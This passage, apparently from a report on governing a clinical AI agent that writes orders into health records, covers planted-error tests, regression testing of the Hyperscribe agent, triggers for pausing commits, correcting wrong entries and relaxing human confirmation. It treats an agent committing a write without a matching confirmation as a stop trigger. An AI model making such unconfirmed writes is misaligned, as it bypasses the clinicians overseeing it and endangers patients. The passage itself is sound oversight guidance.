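Planted errors can also make doctors more attentive, because doctors encounter errors more often and get feedback. The extra attention is good for patients, but the catch rate may drop when the tests stop. If managers use the results to punish individuals, doctors may start rejecting anything unusual, so the hospital should also track how often they reject sound proposals.

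### Retesting the agent when it changes

A new model or a reworded instruction can change what the agent proposes without affecting the gate. Shah and colleagues give the most detailed account of how to manage this, having built a test set for Hyperscribe, Canvas Medical's agent that turns visits into chart updates.

The set has 823 cases, 736 of them from real visits. For each case, two clinicians independently compared several of the agent's outputs, picked the best and the worst, and wrote weighted criteria for a good result. A language model then scored new outputs against the criteria. Shah and colleagues tested seven versions of Hyperscribe on all the cases, and the median score rose from 84% to 95%.

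Nearly all of that improvement came in one step. The first four versions differed in their instructions, guardrails and data formats, but all scored between 83% and 84%. The fifth used newer foundation models and scored 94.7%. The weakest outputs improved even more, with the lower quartile rising from between 50% and 58% to about 80%. Changing the model can evidently affect scores more than months of adjustment, and presumably it could also lower them.

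Shah and colleagues also analysed 107 comments from users in late 2025. Error reports fell from 79% of the comments in September to 30% in December, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. In one reported error, Hyperscribe had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. Such reports became rare after the team changed the instructions and the transcription service. But the comments were voluntary and came from early adopters, so these percentages don't measure the error rate.

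Canvas Medical paid for the study, and its staff and contractors ran it. The study measured the quality of the output, not whether reviewers caught mistakes in it, so a score of 95% is no evidence about the confirmation step. The clinicians found it hardest to write criteria for treatment plans, including medication changes and imaging orders, which are among the writes that most need a gate.

The method is still worth copying. Writing and checking the criteria took clinicians 919 hours, but running a new version through the set cost about $3,600. A hospital could start with 50 of its own cases, add every serious mistake it finds, and reject any new version that does worse.

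### When to go back to drafts only

In drafts-only mode, the agent keeps preparing proposals, but the backend commits none of them. A doctor who agrees with one enters the order in the EHR by hand. This takes longer and allows typing mistakes, but it prevents the agent from writing to the record while still letting doctors use its proposals.

Some events should trigger the change at once, without a meeting:

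- The EHR contains a write by the agent with no matching confirmation.
- The backend commits an order to the wrong patient's record.
- A planted error reaches the EHR.
- The audit log stops recording.
- The model changes before anyone has retested it.

Other signs need thresholds. A hospital might stop commits for a drug class if doctors miss more than a fifth of the planted errors in that class, or for a whole ward if very fast confirmations double within a month. These numbers are illustrative. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire clinical AI in practice, so for now the thresholds are a matter of judgement. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends that clinicians and the informatics team set them together rather than leave them to the vendor.

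The chapter also recommends that hospitals specify who may pause and resume the system, what staff do in the meantime, and how often somebody tests the switch. It suggests rehearsing a pause, which may reveal that the pause doesn't reach every component or that the fallback needs someone who doesn't work at weekends. In supervised mode, the rehearsal should include orders that a doctor has confirmed but the backend hasn't yet sent. The server should cancel the tokens for these orders and tell the doctor, who may otherwise believe that the patient is getting the drug.

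### Correcting a wrong write

If a wrong potassium order has reached the EHR, the first step is to phone the nurse, because a correction on the screen may come too late. If the patient has already had the dose, a doctor has to decide whether they need monitoring or treatment.

Then someone corrects the record without deleting the entry. In FHIR, an order that should never have existed, and that nobody acted on, gets the status "entered in error". That status would be misleading if the nurse has given the drug, so the order should show as stopped or completed, and the record must still show the dose. If the agent prepares the correction, a clinician has to confirm it.

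The corrected entry should show what changed. When a patient approves a fix in HealthClaw's tool for correcting health records, the software saves a Provenance resource with the time, the reason, and the old and new values. This record matters more than usual because old versions can't be retrieved from HealthClaw's own storage.

A wrong entry, such as a false diagnosis, may also have spread to a referral letter, a message to the patient or another proposal that the agent based on it. The hospital can use the Provenance sources to find those proposals, but it has to contact anyone outside the hospital who received a copy. It should also search for the same mistake in other patients' records, starting with writes from the same model version.

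### When to stop asking for confirmation

A hospital that wants to drop the gate for some writes should drop it for one narrow class at a time, such as repeat A1c orders for adults with stable diabetes. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* accepts review after the fact only if staff can easily reverse the actions, there are too many to review individually, and the hospital can reliably detect unusual ones before they cause harm.

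A low rejection rate is poor evidence for this step, since careless review also produces one. The hospital needs independent reviewers to check a large sample of the agent's original proposals, before any doctor's edits. If they find no harmful errors in 1,000 A1c proposals, the true rate of harmful errors is probably below 0.3%. That may well be good enough for a blood test, particularly if doctors ordering the same test by hand do no better. The hospital should also have records showing that staff noticed and cancelled mistaken A1c orders in time.

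For dangerous drugs, this standard is nearly impossible to meet. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 potassium orders is seriously wrong, reviewers would have to check 30,000 orders and find no such errors. At two minutes each, this would take 1,000 hours, and a new model could make the result obsolete before they finished.

Once the hospital removes the gate for a class of orders, it loses the rejections and edits that would have revealed a problem, so it should keep sending a random share of those orders, perhaps one in twenty, to a doctor for confirmation. If the model, the agent's instructions or the group of patients changes, the agent's permission to place these orders without confirmation should lapse until the hospital has tested that class again.
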